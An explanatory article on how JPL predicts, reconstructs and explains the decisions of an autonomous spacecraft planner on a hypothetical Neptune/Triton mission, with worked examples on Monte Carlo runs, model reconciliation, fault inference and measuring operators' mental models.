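### Running the goals thousands of times

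JPL uses the Monte Carlo method to estimate the range of possible results. For each run, the software draws a random value from every distribution, simulates the flyby and stores what happened. The simulator includes a copy of MEXEC, a mock plume detector, and models of the spacecraft's position, temperature, power, storage, instruments and surroundings. The approach builds on Copilot, a tool for the Perseverance rover that simulates variation in how long activities take. The Neptune version adds faults, science events, and variation in power, heat and data.

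The number of runs determines which outcomes the team is likely to see. Suppose an outcome has a 2 percent chance of occurring on a flyby. The chance that 50 independent runs all miss it is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, in which case a team relying on those runs would have no sign that it was possible. The team would need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. In 10,000 runs, it would appear about 200 times, which is enough to study how it comes about.

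By the same arithmetic, a bad outcome that never appears in 50 runs could still have a true probability of almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it never appears in 10,000 runs, the limit is about 0.03 percent. Combinations of events need the most runs. If a camera reset has a 2 percent chance, a late plume has a 5 percent chance, and the two are independent, they would coincide in about 10 runs out of 10,000.

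Each run simulates many hours of flight, so a large set of runs takes a lot of computing. If a ten-hour flyby ran at 100 times real speed, one run would take six minutes and 10,000 runs would take 1,000 hours on a single machine. Five hundred machines could finish in two hours. JPL therefore designed its prediction engine to queue runs and share them among as many machines as the job needs, whether it has a handful of runs or hundreds of thousands.

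Choosing the inputs more carefully can reduce the number of runs needed. In 2021 Castano and colleagues planned to try Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally probable slices and draws from every slice, so that the runs don't cluster around typical values. By 2023 JPL had reported software that learned from simulations where to sample next. A related technique, importance sampling, simulates rare events more often than they would occur, then corrects for this when computing probabilities. The engine could simulate the camera reset in half of its runs instead of 2 percent, and count each reset run as 0.04 of a run (0.02 / 0.5). In 200 runs, the team would have about 100 resets to examine instead of four.

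### From ten thousand runs to a decision

Nobody can read the timelines of 10,000 runs, so the software in Castano and colleagues' 2023 design groups the runs by the goals the spacecraft achieved and by the anomalies that occurred, and shows the percentage of runs in each group.

The magnetometer request is an example of what operators can learn from the groups. In this example, the flyby lasts 30 hours, a plume appears on 30 percent of flybys and is equally likely to appear in any hour, and the sun angle always suits the camera. As before, each hour of magnetometer data uses 3 of the 100 units of storage, and each plume observation uses 10. The spacecraft has room for all five plume observations if it detects the plume within the first 16 hours, and for fewer after that. The table compares the original goals with the revised ones, which reserve 50 units for plume observations.

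| Outcome | Original goals | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| No plume | 7,000 runs, 30 hours of magnetometer data | 7,000 runs, 16 hours of magnetometer data |
| Plume, all five observations | 1,600 runs | 3,000 runs |
| Plume, one to four observations | 1,400 runs | None |

With the original goals, the spacecraft falls short on nearly half of the flybys that have a plume. The reserve prevents this but loses 14 hours of magnetometer data on each flyby without a plume, and most flybys have none. A plume scientist and a magnetosphere scientist could reasonably disagree about that tradeoff, but they would at least be discussing the same numbers, which is difficult when each has a different flyby in mind.

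JPL's displays help teams make this kind of comparison. The 2021 mock-up lists outcomes from most to least likely, with green and red arrows showing how a new goal changes the odds. A timeline overlays the storage, battery and instrument modes from all the runs as a shaded band, which users can filter by outcome. If the lower edge of the battery band approaches its limit, an engineer can call up those runs and look for what they have in common. The displays also compare each new plan with a baseline, because changing one goal can affect others.

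A separate view shows each campaign's projected progress over the whole mission, with its uncertainty. Some risks are larger at this scale, since an outcome with a 2 percent chance on each flyby has about a one-in-three chance of happening at least once in 20 flybys. But a team may accept a poor result on one flyby if the campaign can probably make up for it on another.

### How a prediction can mislead

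The percentages are only as accurate as the simulation's inputs. If plumes appear on 10 percent of flybys instead of 30, the original goals fall short on about 5 percent of all flybys, not 14. More runs would not correct an error in the inputs. Ten thousand runs can estimate a 2 percent probability to within about 0.3 percentage points, but if the outcome depends on a camera fault that is twice as likely as the engineers believe, the true probability may be nearer 4 percent. Inputs can also vary together. A cold spacecraft may need more heater power and take longer to warm up its instruments. If the simulation draws the two values independently, it will produce too few runs in which both are high.

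A more serious problem arises when the ground copy and the onboard planner share a wrong assumption. Suppose engineers have overestimated the battery's capacity and both programs use their figure. The onboard planner will calculate that the battery can support a long observation, and every simulation will give the same result. Operators who learned from those simulations will also expect the observation to be possible, so the whole team will share a wrong model of the flyby.

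The premature "complete" reports on the ASTERIA satellite were an error of this type. A simulation of the planner that took these reports as true would have shown the tasks running one after another. A simulator can catch such errors only if it models the spacecraft separately from the planner and the two models don't come from the same mistaken source. The JPL group's planned comparison of predictions with the reconstructed state could expose such a mistake after a flyby.

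Grouping also becomes less helpful as plans grow. Ten optional goals can produce 1,024 combinations of achieved and missed goals, and 20 can produce more than a million. Most combinations will be very unlikely, but 10,000 runs of a large plan could still yield hundreds of groups, many with only a few runs. Coarser groups are easier to review, but they can combine runs that had the same outcome for different reasons. For example, two runs may miss the same strip of Triton, one because the planner switched to observing a plume and the other because a camera reset, which is the only one of the two that is a problem.

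Vaquero and colleagues acknowledge that no team can anticipate every scenario, and that working through outcomes one at a time is "not trivial". A summary can also increase operators' confidence without improving their understanding. An operator who reads that 86 percent of runs went well knows how often to expect trouble, but may not know what the planner would do in the other 14 percent, or why.

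### Why a goal was left out, and what to change

Before uplink, operators are most likely to ask why the planner left out something they requested. The Task Network tool suggests likely reasons, which the software infers from its models, and operators can look for other reasons in the graph of tasks.

JPL also wanted the software to recommend a fix, such as a constraint to add or change. Its 2021 mock-up of the mission view included a few recommendations, but the paper left the tools for explanation and advice to future work. A year later, Vaquero and colleagues still described explaining the planner's decisions as future work and pointed to Crosscheck, which explains schedules for Perseverance, as an example to follow. In *Explaining AI decisions in autonomous satellite scheduling*, Powell and Riccardi (2024) counted only a handful of recent papers on the problem for satellites and named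 lack of trust as one factor limiting the adoption of AI.

The JPL group connected the two problems in *Outcome Prediction and Explainability for Mission Operations of Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023), by Alberto Candela, Tiago Vaquero and colleagues. An ICAPS workshop on explainable planning accepted the paper (*HAXP*, 2023), and JPL's 2023 poster cites it as one of the project's publications. According to the poster, the project's prediction software could by then group outcomes, sample selectively and relate the mission's metrics to the sources of variability.

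Relating metrics to variability gives a basic kind of explanation. In the magnetometer example, among the runs in which a plume appears, those with fewer than five plume observations are those in which it appeared after the sixteenth hour. Camera faults and slow warm-ups make no difference. The team can then see that the plume's timing matters, but not which rule to change, because the correlation doesn't include the open-ended request for magnetometer data that filled the storage. The poster gives no figures for how well the software's explanations work, and its advice to future missions includes supporting the explanation of specific outcomes.

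### Model reconciliation

In automated planning, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal account of what an explanation of a plan should contain. It assumes that a plan puzzles someone because their model of the task differs from the planner's. The explanation should therefore correct the person's model until the plan makes sense. Listing the planner's reasoning step by step would help little, because the person would still be judging it by a different model.

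Their definition starts with a plan that is the best available under the planner's model. An explanation is a set of changes that brings the person's model closer to the planner's, such that the plan is also the best available under the changed model. The smallest such set is called a minimally complete explanation. To find it, a program searches through possible sets of changes and solves the planning problem again for each one to check whether the plan is now the best.

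Suppose a flyby allows 60 minutes for science and the spacecraft has 100 units of storage. Mapping takes 35 minutes and 70 units, and a spectrometer scan takes 20 minutes and 25 units. An operator adds these up to 55 minutes and 95 units and expects the spacecraft to do both. The planner schedules only the mapping, which has higher priority, because its model includes two constraints the operator doesn't know about. The spectrometer needs a 10-minute warm-up, during which no instrument can collect data, and 10 units of storage must always stay free.

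| What the operator knows | Time needed (60 minutes available) | Storage needed | Storage available | Does the scan seem to fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither constraint | 55 minutes | 95 units | 100 units | Yes |
| The warm-up | 65 minutes | 95 units | 100 units | No |
| The storage margin | 55 minutes | 95 units | 90 units | No |
| Both constraints | 65 minutes | 95 units | 90 units | No |

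Either constraint alone is enough to justify the planner's choice, so the smallest explanation contains only one. That is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether the planner made a mistake, but an operator who wants to restore the scan to the plan needs both. If the explanation mentions only the warm-up, the operator might schedule it before the 60 minutes begin, run the planner again and find the scan still missing.

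Software that tests one change at a time would also have trouble here. Removing either the warm-up or the storage margin alone does not restore the scan, so each constraint would appear irrelevant. Another paper at the 2023 workshop, by Yuta Tsuchiya and Masaki Hamamoto, evaluates the contributions of constraints with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors. In this example, each constraint would receive half the blame, but an adviser would still have to work out that the team must relax both.

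A minimal explanation can also mislead. Suppose mapping takes only 28 minutes, as the planner's model has it, while the operator still believes it takes 35. Mapping, warm-up and scan would then need 58 minutes, which fits the time available, so only the storage margin rules out the scan. But telling the operator about the warm-up would still make the plan look right, because the operator's total would be 65 minutes. The operator would mistake a true statement for the reason, and would be puzzled again on learning how long mapping really takes. To address this weakness, Chakraborti and colleagues defined a second type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which remains sufficient whatever else the person later learns about the planner's model. In this example, it would be the storage margin.

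Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Grover and colleagues tested the theory with people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2019). They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a building had an up-to-date map and a human commander outside had an old one. Some participants played the robot and explained its route to the commander. Many of their explanations matched types that the theory defines. Other participants played the commander and judged the robot's plan after receiving explanations generated by the researchers' algorithms. Participants who received a complete explanation could generally tell whether the plan was the best one.

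These results support the basic idea, but operating a spacecraft is a much harder case. A blocked corridor on a map and its effect on a route are easy to understand, while the effect of a storage margin on a 30-hour schedule is not. The commanders were also judging a plan they had already seen, whereas operators have to anticipate what the planner will do in situations nobody has shown them.

One objection to the theory is that the software needs a model of what the person believes to compare with its own, and JPL's planner has no model of its operators. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) extended the method to cases where the person's model is uncertain, or where several people have different models and need one explanation that works for all. The second case resembles a mission team. DR-HAI, a method by Stylianos Vasileiou and colleagues that also appears in the 2023 workshop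 programme, uses a dialogue between the person and the software and does not assume that the software knows the person's model at the start.

The original theory also assumes that the planner's plan is optimal and that people recognize the best plan once they have the right facts. But schedulers that place tasks one at a time by simple rules can leave out a goal that a better schedule would have included. Correcting the operator's beliefs about power or storage would not make that omission look right, because the scheduling rule caused it. Castano and colleagues observe that when such rules are hard to model, operators can run the same code as the spacecraft, which reproduces its decisions faithfully but is much harder to interpret.

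For a spacecraft, the most important objection to reconciliation is that it changes the operator's model to match the planner's, never the reverse. An operator who expected the scan to fit might know from the last flyby that the spectrometer now warms up in four minutes. The scan would still not fit because of the storage margin, but the planner's model would be out of date, and the team should correct it before uplink. Reconciliation would instead replace the operator's correct figure with the planner's old one.

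## Working out what the spacecraft did and why

Before a flyby, a team simulates thousands of possible outcomes. The actual outcome may be one of these or one that nobody simulated. Afterward, downlink engineers have to find out which activities ran, why the planner chose them over others, and whether the result is what the uplink team wanted. They also have to determine the spacecraft's current state, as on a conventional mission.

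The questions of what a spacecraft did and why are hard to separate. A Triton flyby may return half a map because the planner switched to observing a plume or because a camera reset. The planner may also have overestimated the storage that the remaining frames needed, in which case its model needs correcting.

JPL reported in 2023 that once engineers have reconstructed what ran onboard, the spacecraft's autonomy does not directly affect many of their other tasks, such as checking subsystems and analysing science data.

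### How a planner can hide a fault

Conventional alarms go off when a value crosses its limit, but an onboard planner tries to keep values within their limits. Castano and colleagues noted in 2023 that this makes the spacecraft's state easier to estimate. Keeping values within limits also removes some of the evidence that would have exposed a weak subsystem.

In an example with invented numbers, a healthy battery begins a flyby with 100 units of charge. Mapping uses 30, a spectrometer scan uses 40, and the planner must never let the charge fall below 30. The battery recharges at 10 units an hour while the spacecraft waits between activities. The planner can scan straight after mapping and finish at 30 units. An ageing battery that holds only 90 units has 60 left after mapping, and a scan would take it down to 20. The planner therefore waits an hour for the battery to reach 70 units before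 scanning.

| Battery charge | Healthy, scan on time | Healthy, slow spectrometer warm-up | Weak battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| After mapping | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| When the scan begins | 70 | 80, an hour late | 70, an hour late |
| After the scan | 30 | 40 | 30 |

With the weak battery, the spacecraft completes both activities and no alarm sounds. The late scan looks normal because a healthy spacecraft also scans late when its spectrometer warms up slowly. During the scan, the charge matches that of the healthy spacecraft that scanned on time. The fault becomes clear only when an engineer compares the run with a healthy one that had the same timing and finds the charge 10 units lower throughout. If nobody makes this comparison, the fault may first show on a later flyby that has no spare hour, when the planner has to drop the scan.

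Operators can also miss a problem when fault-protection software works around it. In one of Castano and colleagues' Neptune scenarios, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn. The software interrupts a camera observation to compensate, and the planner reschedules the observation. The scientists still get their images, so an engineer who checked only the list of completed goals would have no reason to investigate the extra power use.

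### Reconstructing the run

JPL built a Plan Reconstruction tool that takes the start, end and status of each task from event records that MEXEC already produces, so a mission can use it without changing its flight software. Engineers can replay how the plan evolved and compare it with the tasks that ran. They can also see where the planner's forecast of a resource differed from the resource's estimated level.

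In 2024 Sriramya Bhamidipati, Castano and colleagues described a fuller record of a run, showing when each task passed through MEXEC's six stages: waiting, sending the command, running, waiting for an end condition, cleaning up and complete. The stage at which a task failed suggests where to look for the cause. If the task never got past waiting, its conditions did not hold in time, and the engineer should check the spacecraft's state. If it failed after sending its command, it is better to start with the instrument that received the command.

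The record also separates a task's own result from its overall result. If the spacecraft vibrates while a camera takes three pictures, the pictures may all be blurred. MEXEC would still log the task as a success because the camera did everything it was told to do, but the overall result would be a failure. A person or program has to examine the pictures to find that out, so a list of successful tasks may overstate the science the flyby achieved.

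### Finding the predictions that match

Operators instinctively compare telemetry with a prediction, but for an autonomous spacecraft they have thousands to choose from. In JPL's design, engineers first select the group of simulated outcomes closest to what happened. For a flyby with an early plume, they would discard the simulations without plumes and overlay the rest on the telemetry. Agreement suggests that the spacecraft behaved as the uplink team expected, and a mismatch may mean a fault or an error in the ground models.

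The tool can then hide every event record that the simulations led engineers to expect, leaving a list of unpredicted events and predicted events that never appeared. For a plume flyby, a plume detection would drop off the list, while a camera reset would stay on it. But the simulations also include faults. If an engineer selects a group of runs in which the camera reset, the tool will treat a real reset as expected and hide it, even though it may still need attention.

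Castano and colleagues concluded that operators should replace the term "nominal" with "in family", meaning that a run resembles the simulated ones. Their 2024 work with Bhamidipati quantifies this resemblance using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that matches words spoken at different speeds. It aligns two runs whose tasks started at slightly different times, so that a short delay does not make them look unrelated.

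The software gives each simulated run two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely its tasks match those of the real run and one for how closely states such as power and storage match. For the runs that rank highest on both, it averages the two scores and reports the best average. The engineers could then look up the conditions that produced the closest simulation, which may indicate what the real spacecraft encountered.

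The test of the method used a simulated one-hour plan with ten tasks and five states, and 150 predictions. A run meant to be in family, or consistent with the predictions, had mean scores of 0.78 for tasks and 0.85 for states. A run meant to be out of family had mean scores of 0.0014 for tasks and 0.13 for states.

The gap is large, but the test was easy. The researchers made all 150 predictions by adding bias and noise to a single run, so they never tested the method on several very different plans that were all acceptable. They also tested only two runs, one of each kind, and neither was borderline. They assumed that the simulations adequately represented what the spacecraft might do, so they treated an out-of-family run as an anomaly. On a real mission, a healthy spacecraft might also produce an out-of-family run if it met conditions that nobody had simulated.

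A faulty spacecraft can also be in family. If the team had included weak batteries among its simulations, the run with the weak battery would closely match one of them and receive a high score. To check the battery, an engineer should select healthy simulations by the tasks and their timing alone, then compare the battery charge. In the cycle that Vaquero and colleagues describe, the team also updates its models after the comparison, so the next predictions would start from 90 units.

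### Why one task ran and another did not

Reconstructing a run shows that the spectrometer started at 14:40, but not why it did not start at 14:00. JPL designed another tool, the Downlink Inspector, to explain such decisions. It shows each task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks, and when each constraint allowed a task to run.

In a simple case, Triton is in view from 14:00 to 16:00, the spectrometer finishes warming up at 14:10, and the storage is full until a transmission to Earth frees some space at 14:40. The scan needs Triton in view, a warm spectrometer and free storage, so it can't start before 14:40. The tool can also highlight the tasks that used the storage. If these tasks were map frames with a lower priority than the scan, the engineer would want to know why the planner scheduled them first.

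JPL found that "why" means different things to people in different roles. A power engineer may want to know what drained the battery, a scientist why a plume received two observations instead of five, and an autonomy engineer whether the scheduling rule worked as designed. They can all start from the same reconstruction, but a one-sentence explanation is unlikely to satisfy everyone.

### Estimating what the spacecraft did not send

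The spacecraft may report its storage only once an hour, or never report a quantity that influenced the planner. Engineers can estimate the missing values from the telemetry they have and from models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and the planner.

JPL used a Kalman filter for quantities that change continuously. The filter combines a model's prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to the less uncertain of the two. If the model predicts 60 units of storage in use with a standard deviation of 4, and telemetry reads 64 with a standard deviation of 2, the variances are 16 and 4. The filter moves 16 / (16 + 4), or 80 percent, of the way from the prediction to the reading, so its estimate is 63.2. The group designed a hidden Markov model for states with distinct values, such as whether an instrument is working or broken. This model infers the unseen state from event records.

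The Kalman filter reuses the planner's own models of what each task does. This saves work, and JPL had found that missions are reluctant to adopt tools that require them to build new models. But any error in the planner's models also affects the filter. Such an error shows up as a persistent difference between prediction and measurement when telemetry arrives, but without telemetry the filter uses the same wrong figure as the planner.

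Some explanations involve many states at once, and in 2021 the JPL group proposed modelling those states in stages. Engineers begin with a state effect diagram, which lists the states and has an arrow from each one to those it affects. In JPL's example, a magnetometer's reading depends on the magnetic fields of Neptune and Triton, the spacecraft's position and orientation, the instrument's temperature and health, and interference from the spacecraft itself. The diagram contains no equations. It breaks a large modelling problem into small ones that different specialists can work on, such as how temperature affects calibration.

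A goal elaboration diagram does something similar for the planner, linking each goal to the actions that serve it and the conditions for taking them. For the magnetometer, the goal might be to record magnetic activity in detail without wasting storage. The software would sample quickly when the average reading or its variation passes a threshold, and slowly otherwise. Engineers can also use the diagram in reverse. If the software was sampling slowly, they can infer that the readings were probably calm, even if none reached Earth.

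The group then combined the diagrams and the telemetry in a factor graph. Each unknown quantity is a variable, with a separate copy for each moment if it changes over time. Factors are functions that connect the variables and give higher values to more plausible combinations. One factor might express how quickly the magnetic field usually changes, and another how much a reading tends to differ from the true field. Software multiplies the factors and searches for the combination of variable values with the highest product.

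The software can also use the graph to judge whether a sensor has failed. Suppose a magnetometer gives readings of 50, 51, 80 and 52, with an instrument error of about one unit, and the field normally changes by about one unit between readings. If the software accepts all four readings, its best estimate of the field still leaves a total squared error of about 433. If it detaches the third reading from the graph as faulty, the error falls below 1. Removing data never increases the error, so the software should also add a penalty for how unlikely a fault is. Even with that penalty, a fault would be the better explanation here unless it was extraordinarily rare.

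That conclusion depends on the assumption that the field changes slowly. Magnetic field lines around a planet occasionally break and reconnect, and detecting this is one of the goals in JPL's Neptune scenarios. If the model doesn't account for these events, the software could misclassify one as a sensor fault.

### A readable planner model or an exact copy

Goal elaboration diagrams suit planners that explicitly optimize for the goals they receive. They work less well for planners that follow rules of thumb, because those planners' decisions are less closely tied to their goals. For those planners, Castano and colleagues suggested running the planner's own code on the ground instead, although this model is less readable.

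An exact copy also needs exact inputs, and the spacecraft probably cannot send all of them. If the ground's estimate of free storage is off by one unit, the copy may schedule a scan that the spacecraft skipped, and the engineer cannot tell whether the estimate or something else caused the difference.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by running the copy many times with slightly different guesses at the spacecraft's state, then keeping the guesses that lead to the decisions in the event records. If the copy skips the scan only when fewer than 25 units of storage are free, the spacecraft's storage must have been nearly full when it skipped the scan. This method takes a lot of computing, and several different states may lead to the same decisions.

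Even a perfect replay shows only what the code does. If the planner has a bug, the copy has it too, so the replay will confirm that the planner would skip the scan but won't show that this was a mistake. A readable model of the intended behaviour can help reveal the bug because its predictions can differ from the code's output. It is probably best to use the code to check what happened and the readable model to judge whether it made sense, although the two may also differ because the readable model is too simple.

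### Is the detector wrong, or is there no plume?

A plume detector that reports nothing is a smaller example of the same difficulty. There may be no plume, or someone may have set the detector's threshold too high. The JPL group used this case to demonstrate factor graphs, in which each reading connects a variable for the plume to one for the threshold. The numbers below are illustrative.

Before the flyby, scientists estimate a 30 percent chance that a site has a plume lasting through all of the observations, and engineers estimate an independent 5 percent chance that the detector is misset. When set correctly, the detector reports a real plume 90 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. When misset, it reports a real plume only 10 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The spacecraft looks at the site three times, and the detector reports nothing.

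For each of the four possible situations, the calculation multiplies the situation's probability before the readings by the chance that it would produce three negative readings, assuming that the readings' errors are independent. It then divides each product by the sum of all four, 0.6164, to get the situation's probability after the readings.

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of three negatives | Product | Probability afterwards |
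|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plume, detector correct | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.05% |
| Plume, detector misset | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.0109 | 1.8% |
| No plume, detector correct | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 0.5702 | 92.5% |
| No plume, detector misset | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 1 | 0.0350 | 5.7% |

The chance of a plume has fallen from 30 percent to about 2 percent. If there is a plume, the chance that the detector is misset is 97 percent, because a correctly set detector would rarely miss the same plume three times. An engineer who assumed the detector was correctly set would put the chance of a plume at 0.05 percent, about 36 times too low.

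Looking at the same site again barely helps to rule out a plume. After ten negative readings, the chance of a plume is still 1.2 percent, because a misset detector would probably have missed it each time. An engineer who saw only the most likely explanation, "no plume, detector correct", would also overlook the 7.5 percent chance that the detector is misset, which matters for every later flyby.

Readings at other sites are more informative, because they use the same detector but don't depend on the same plume. If each site independently had a 30 percent chance of a plume, and three readings at each of ten sites are all negative, the probability that the detector is misset rises to 79 percent. But that figure depends on the scientists' initial estimate of how common plumes are. If only 3 percent of sites have plumes, the same 30 readings give a probability of about 23 percent. Nobody can tell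 which figure is right from the detector's yes-or-no reports alone, because a moon with few plumes and an insensitive detector produce much the same record.

### What to send home

Sending more engineering data would resolve some of these ambiguities but leave less room for science data. JPL's 2022 plans included measuring how uncertainty falls as data volume rises. Until missions have such measurements, they can at least compare the size of a record with the questions it would answer.

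Operators first need event records for the start, end and status of each task, because the rest of the analysis depends on them. To explain decisions, Castano and colleagues proposed sending compact snapshots of the planner's state. A mission could send a snapshot only when a replan changed the schedule, and add a short entry for each skipped task giving the constraint that blocked it and the value the planner was using. At 20 bytes each, 500 such entries would total 10 kilobytes. An uncompressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 12 bits per pixel, takes up about 1.6 megabytes, more than 150 times as much.

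Engineers need a record of the value the planner used because it can differ from the real one. If an entry shows that the planner skipped the scan because it estimated that only 20 units of storage were free, engineers can check that estimate against the storage telemetry. If 40 units were free, the fault lies in the estimate. Without the entry, they might spend days looking for a scheduling error.

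For the plume detector, the spacecraft should report the threshold in use, so operators could immediately see whether it matched the command. It should also send the detector's score for each reading. Many scores just below the threshold would suggest that the setting was too strict. If the camera's gain was wrong and the plumes never showed up in the images, the scores would not help, but a few small images from sites the detector judged empty might help.

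A spacecraft can store some records and send them only when operators ask. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) describes a scale on which highly automated spacecraft report their actions and results to the ground, while fully autonomous ones provide reports on request. Requesting records suits rare puzzles, such as a scan that disappeared from the plan, but the spacecraft must still have the records when the request arrives. At Neptune, a request and its reply take about eight hours, and engineers may need days to work out what to request. A planner that deletes old snapshots to make room for the next flyby's images could erase the explanation before engineers know they need it.

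## Choosing measures that show whether understanding is shared

An engineer may be satisfied with their explanation of why a scan disappeared from the plan and still be wrong. To find out whether JPL's tools prevent this, researchers have to compare what operators believe about the planner with what it does. But *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that many experiments on shared mental models never measure the models. In one from 1999, the researchers treated shared displays as equivalent to a shared model of the task.

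### Designing the study

A user study can test whether operators who see the grouped outcomes of 10,000 simulated flybys can predict the planner's choices better than operators who see only the most likely timeline. The broader question of whether these tools help operators is too vague to test.

The researchers then decide who should know what. If a test covered everything, a thermal engineer would lose points for not knowing plume science. Nancy Cooke's measures for specialized teams include one that tests people only on their own role and another on their colleagues' roles. She found that teams often learn more about each other's roles over time, and that this goes with better performance. A spacecraft study probably needs both kinds of measure, since a downlink engineer can't judge a flyby without knowing why the scientists ranked plumes above mapping.

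The scenario should include cases in which a good and a poor mental model lead to different predictions. In the magnetometer example, an operator might wrongly believe that giving plume observations top priority reserves storage for them. If a plume appears after five hours, both this operator and a colleague who understands the planner will correctly predict all five observations. If it appears after 25 hours, the spacecraft has room for only two, which the colleague will predict but the operator will not.

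This is the main reason to plant a surprise in the scenario, as Castano and colleagues did when they added a camera reset to a role-play. Researchers need to know the correct prediction in advance, which they can find by running the planner. They should also mix the surprise with ordinary flybys, because participants start looking for more surprises after the first one catches them out.

Without a comparison condition, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. To test the grouped outcomes, the researchers would give a comparison group the same goals and training but only the most likely timeline. To test the effect of the autonomy, they would compare operators using the planner with operators using a conventional command sequence. *Let's Think Together!*, a study of three-person teams in a simulated emergency-response task, compared teams that had one or two AI members with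 all-human teams. That design can show what happens when software replaces people, but not whether a particular display helps. Researchers can also manipulate the understanding itself. *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, the Georgia Tech dissertation, varied how correct the task model was and how complete the team model was.

Before collecting data, the researchers should write down what result would count as failure. For the grouped outcomes, failure might mean that predictions in the difficult cases improve by less than ten percentage points, or that operators become more confident without becoming more accurate. The second result would be worse than no effect, and researchers who measured only confidence would report it as a success.

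### Concept maps and paired ratings

Psychologists often measure mental models by asking people how the parts of a task relate to one another. In paired ratings, participants rate every pair in a list of concepts from their task. A common scale runs from −4 (more of one requires less of the other) to 4 (more of one requires more of the other). For a Triton flyby, the concepts might include free storage, mapping and plume detection. Ten concepts make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so the list has to be short.

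van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, describe several alternatives. In card sorting, people put cards describing incidents into piles that make sense to them. In concept mapping, they arrange a given set of concepts into a diagram. Researchers can also build the map themselves from what people say in their own words, which gives the researchers less influence over its content.

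Programs such as Pathfinder turn ratings of how closely pairs of concepts are related into a network, then calculate how much two people's networks overlap. Simpler scores, such as the correlation between ratings, can mislead. Suppose one operator rates three pairs 1, 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and another rates them 5, 6 and 7. Their ratings correlate perfectly, although the first operator considers the concepts barely related and the second considers them closely related. *Adaptive Team Performance*, a study of teams with changing membership, therefore also used the distance between ratings, which in this example is about 6.9 out of a possible 10.4.

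Ratings show which concepts people connect, but reveal less about what they expect to happen. Two operators may both rate the link between plume detection and mapping at −4, one because she thinks a detection stops the mapping at once, the other because he thinks the planner finishes the current strip first.

Researchers can also measure only what they think to ask about, so if their list leaves out storage, they won't discover that an operator misunderstands it. Asking about storage, though, may prompt the operator to think about it for the first time. A study that uses both ratings and prediction tests should therefore run the prediction tests first.

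### What studies of human teams found

Much of the evidence that shared models help teams comes from these methods. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 two-person teams of undergraduates fly missions in a PC combat simulator. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts about the task and about the team. Teams whose members had more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. How well they worked together accounted for the entire statistical link between similarity and performance.

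DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies covering about 1,500 teams. Similarity between team members' mental models correlated at 0.33 with team performance, which corresponds to about 11 percent of the variation in performance between teams. It correlated at 0.22 with team process, which covers behaviour such as planning and coordination. The results depended on how the researchers elicited the models.

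| Method | Correlation with performance | Correlation with team process |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Rating scales | 0.39 | −0.05 |

In the rating-scale studies, participants answered questions about the task or team on a fixed scale. Among the methods in the table, rating scales had the strongest correlation with performance but no consistent relationship with team process. The highest correlation with performance overall, 0.56, came from researchers' analysis of what participants said or wrote in their own words, but it is based on only two studies covering 47 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that rating scales measure what people know but not how they organize it. They also warn against reading much into differences between methods, because some of the figures are based on so few studies.

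These correlations concern similarity in teams of people, who can adjust to one another. Accuracy matters more with an onboard planner. Lim and Klein (2006) measured both similarity and accuracy in 71 combat teams and found that accuracy was also associated with better performance.

### Predicting the planner's next choice

Most researchers in the field prefer to measure a mental model by the expectations it produces, according to the 2022 review. This is fairly simple with an onboard planner. A researcher gives each operator the goals, the spacecraft's state and perhaps an event such as a plume detection, then asks which goals the planner will execute. Running the planner on the same case gives the correct answer. Operators should answer separately before they discuss the case, so that a persuasive operator doesn't influence the others' answers.

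Suppose two operators see ten goals ranked by priority, and both predict that the planner will execute goals 1 to 8. The planner instead executes goals 1 to 5 and goal 9.

| Goals | Both operators' prediction | Planner's action | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Execute | Executed | 5 of 5 |
| 6 to 8 | Execute | Skipped | 0 of 3 |
| 9 | Skip | Executed | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | Skip | Skipped | 1 of 1 |

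The operators make the same prediction for all ten goals and are right about six. A study that measured only how similar their predictions were would give them a perfect score. Their accuracy is also unimpressive, because someone who knew nothing about the planner would get six right by predicting that it would execute every goal.

They seem to have overestimated how many goals would fit, and to have assumed that the planner works down the list and stops when it runs out of room. Instead, it skipped goals 6 to 8 and used the remaining room for a lower-priority one. An operator with the wrong expectation might mistake the skipped goals for a fault.

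Suppose a third operator predicts goals 1 to 5 and goal 10. She is right about eight goals but agrees with each of her colleagues on only six. Adding her to the team lowers its average agreement from 100 to 73 percent, even though she understands the planner best.

Operators can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Researchers can check for this by changing one fact and asking for a new prediction. If the planner skipped a scan because storage was full, an operator who thinks the cause was a weak battery will wrongly predict that a full charge brings the scan back. Asking operators for their reasons also helps, but people's accounts of their own thinking are not fully reliable.

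### Scoring uncertain predictions

When the planner's behaviour depends on events that nobody can foresee, operators can state the probability that it will execute each goal. The researcher can then grade their answers with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each outcome counts as 1 if the planner executed the goal and 0 if it did not. The researcher squares the difference between each stated probability and the outcome, then averages the squares. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

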